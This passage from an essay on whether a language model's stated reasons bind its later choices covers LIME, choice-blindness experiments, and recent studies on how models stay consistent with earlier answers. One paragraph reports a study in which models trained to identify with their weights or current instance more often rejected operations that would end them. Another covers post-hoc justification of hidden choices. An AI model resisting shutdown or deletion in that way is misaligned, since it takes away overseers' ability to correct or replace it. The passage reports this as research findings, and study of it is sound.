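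Peters contrasts her with systems such as LIME, which explains the outputs of an opaque classifier. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The explanation never affects the classifier. Suppose a system predicts that a prisoner will reoffend because of his ethnicity, but the explanation cites his age, which is correlated with ethnicity. Unless a programmer intervenes, the explanation will be just as wrong next time. Peters adds that making the classifier match a simple explanation would often defeat its purpose, because its accuracy comes from its complexity.

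His evidence about people comes partly from follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. When participants later chose again, those who had explained a choice they never made tended to pick the face they had defended over the one they had first chosen. In another experiment, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating, and their opinions were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons for that rating.

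This shows that people keep to a choice or an opinion after defending it, but not that they keep to the reason they gave. A participant who says she likes a woman's smile might pick the same photograph again without giving smiles any more weight when she sees new faces. To argue that people also keep to their reasons, Peters relies on the point that they rarely accuse one another of inconsistency. But colleagues may not notice when a recruiter is inconsistent, because they rarely compare her decisions with all her earlier explanations.

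Peters acknowledges that even if people do bind themselves in this way, the original report does not become true. Suppose the flat-chooser takes A over B for its size but prints "I chose A for its light". It then swaps the weights of size and light to match its report. If it compares the same flats again, B wins by 0.75 to 0.42. The machine now does choose mainly by light, but this leads it to reject A.

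When a report is self-binding, the state it describes also comes to depend on the report, instead of the other way around. So experimenters who find that reports match choices have to check which came first. Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and reports in separate context windows, so their models' reports could not have influenced the choices.

Peters's argument does concern causes, but only the causes of future decisions. The argument is harder to extend to language models, because LIME explains the decisions of a separate classifier, whereas a language model both decides and explains. The model's explanation stays in the context window, where it can affect what the model does next.

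### How to test whether a report binds

Suppose a language model chooses flat B over flat A and reports that it did so because B is quieter. An experimenter then offers it new pairs in which the quieter flat is worse in some other way, and counts how often it chooses the quieter one. A high rate would not be enough to show that the report bound the model's later choices. If the model already favored quieter flats, its report was correct, and it would have made the same choices without reporting anything.

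The experimenter therefore needs a second group of conversations in which the model makes the same first choice but gives no reason. The effect of the statement is

$$P(\text{quieter flat} \mid \text{reason stated}) - P(\text{quieter flat} \mid \text{no reason stated})$$

If the model chooses the quieter flat 85% of the time after giving the reason and 70% of the time otherwise, the difference is 15 percentage points.

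A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and it may mention quietness mostly in conversations where something has already made quietness matter more. The experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the reason herself, as Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into Claude's answer. In a randomly chosen half of the conversations, the model's turn says that B is quieter, and in the other half it says that B is brighter, so any difference in later choices must come from the words.

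But the words might have the same effect whoever said them, just by drawing attention to quiet. So further conversations should present the same sentence as another system's reason. If the model follows the reason more closely when it is presented as the model's own, the attribution matters.

An experimenter could also adapt choice blindness experiments. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a procedure for 15 language models in which the user calmly tells the model that it preferred the response it rejected. If the model accepted this and explained the preference, the experimenter could give it new choices to see whether the explanation influenced them.

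It is best to ask a model for its reason after it has chosen, because asking during the choice can change the choice. When *Mind the (DH) Gap! (2026)* asked models to explain risky choices in one sentence as they made them, most models' choices moved closer to those of a perfectly rational economic agent, although more than half of the reasoning models were largely unaffected.

### What language models do after committing themselves

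Published experiments have tested most parts of this design, but apparently none has tested whether a model's stated reason changes its later choices. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model, or no advice, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it. The bias toward the first answer disappeared when that answer appeared to come from a different model, so Gemma wasn't just repeating whatever answer it was shown.

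Marcus Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether one answer affects the answer to a different question. He wrote "Yes" or "No" into a model's turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked, for example, whether chess is physically demanding. He measured the effect as

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{No})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of "yes" to the second question after each first answer. If the chance of "yes" is 73% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No", $\kappa$ is about 1.

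Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, a model's answer to the first question shifted its answer to the second. The compared conversations differed by a single token, so nothing else could have caused the shift. In every model, the effect depended largely on one direction in the activations. When Marcus Armstrong removed the variation along that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained. But in the main experiment, the models were answering as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so they may partly have been staying in character.

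*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)* bears more directly on reasons. It told a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options. The model contained no secret choice at that point, and its later answers were spread across the options. Once it had named an option, its later preference matched that option in about 99% of continuations. Its explanations also followed the choice, so they could justify the option even if they had played no part in selecting it. This reverses what Peters describes, because the model's reasons conformed to its choice.

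There is better evidence that a self-description can change behaviour when the model learns it in training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models (2026)* trained versions of five models to identify with different things, such as their weights (parameters), the current instance or a goal. The training texts contained no preferences or actions. Even so, models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights, and models trained to identify with the current instance became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. In 14 of 20 comparisons, a model became less protective of things it had not learned to identify with, so the training had not made the models resist change in general.

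This partly meets Peters's challenge, because what a model learns to say about itself can become a cause of what it does, even in new conversations. But the experimenters supplied the description, and the models did not arrive at it by explaining a choice.

### Is conformity the same as commitment?

Suppose the missing experiment succeeds, and a model that outputs "quiet" then chooses quieter flats. A critic could reply that the model has merely conformed to its statement. A person who gives a reason commits herself to it, and thinks she has done something wrong if she ignores it.

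Marcus Armstrong's results give this reply some support. He pushed models' activations a fixed distance along the direction that carries the first answer. In the three models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), this moved the second answer the opposite way for up to 21% of questions. In their instruction-tuned counterparts the figure was 14% to 49%, and in one Qwen model it was 96%. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was alone enough to reverse how that Qwen model used the direction. An unrelated instruction shouldn't reverse a commitment. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, whereas someone committed to an answer would want a good reason to abandon it.

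A functionalist can accept all this and still ask what commitment adds to conformity. Akeel Bilgrami's answer, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone with a commitment is prepared to criticise herself for failing to live up to it and to try to do better. Experimenters could test for this by waiting until the model chooses a noisy flat after giving quiet as a reason, then seeing whether it notices the conflict without being prompted. A committed system should then correct the choice, withdraw the reason or explain the exception. Its later choices should fit whichever it did, so apologising and then choosing another noisy flat would not count.

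People learn to do this through upbringing and other people's criticism, and Peters's account depends on that training. The critic may still say that a machine could learn even this without being committed to anything. But if a machine noticed its lapses and corrected them for good reasons, denying that it was committed would no longer help anyone predict its behavior.

The rest of the objection is about obligation. Victoria McGeer holds that when we tell people what we think or want, we give them a way to predict us, so we owe it to them to act accordingly or to tell them we have changed our minds. Whether a machine can owe anyone anything is a moral question that measuring its activations won't answer. It is also separate from the question of self-knowledge, since a recruiter who doesn't care what she owes her colleagues can still know exactly why she rejected an applicant.

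A more practical difference between her and a chatbot is that her colleagues can hold her to what she said last week, because she is the same person and can remember saying it. A language model may take part in thousands of conversations at once, and a reason it gives in one is not available in the others unless its developer adds a memory or trains it on what it said.
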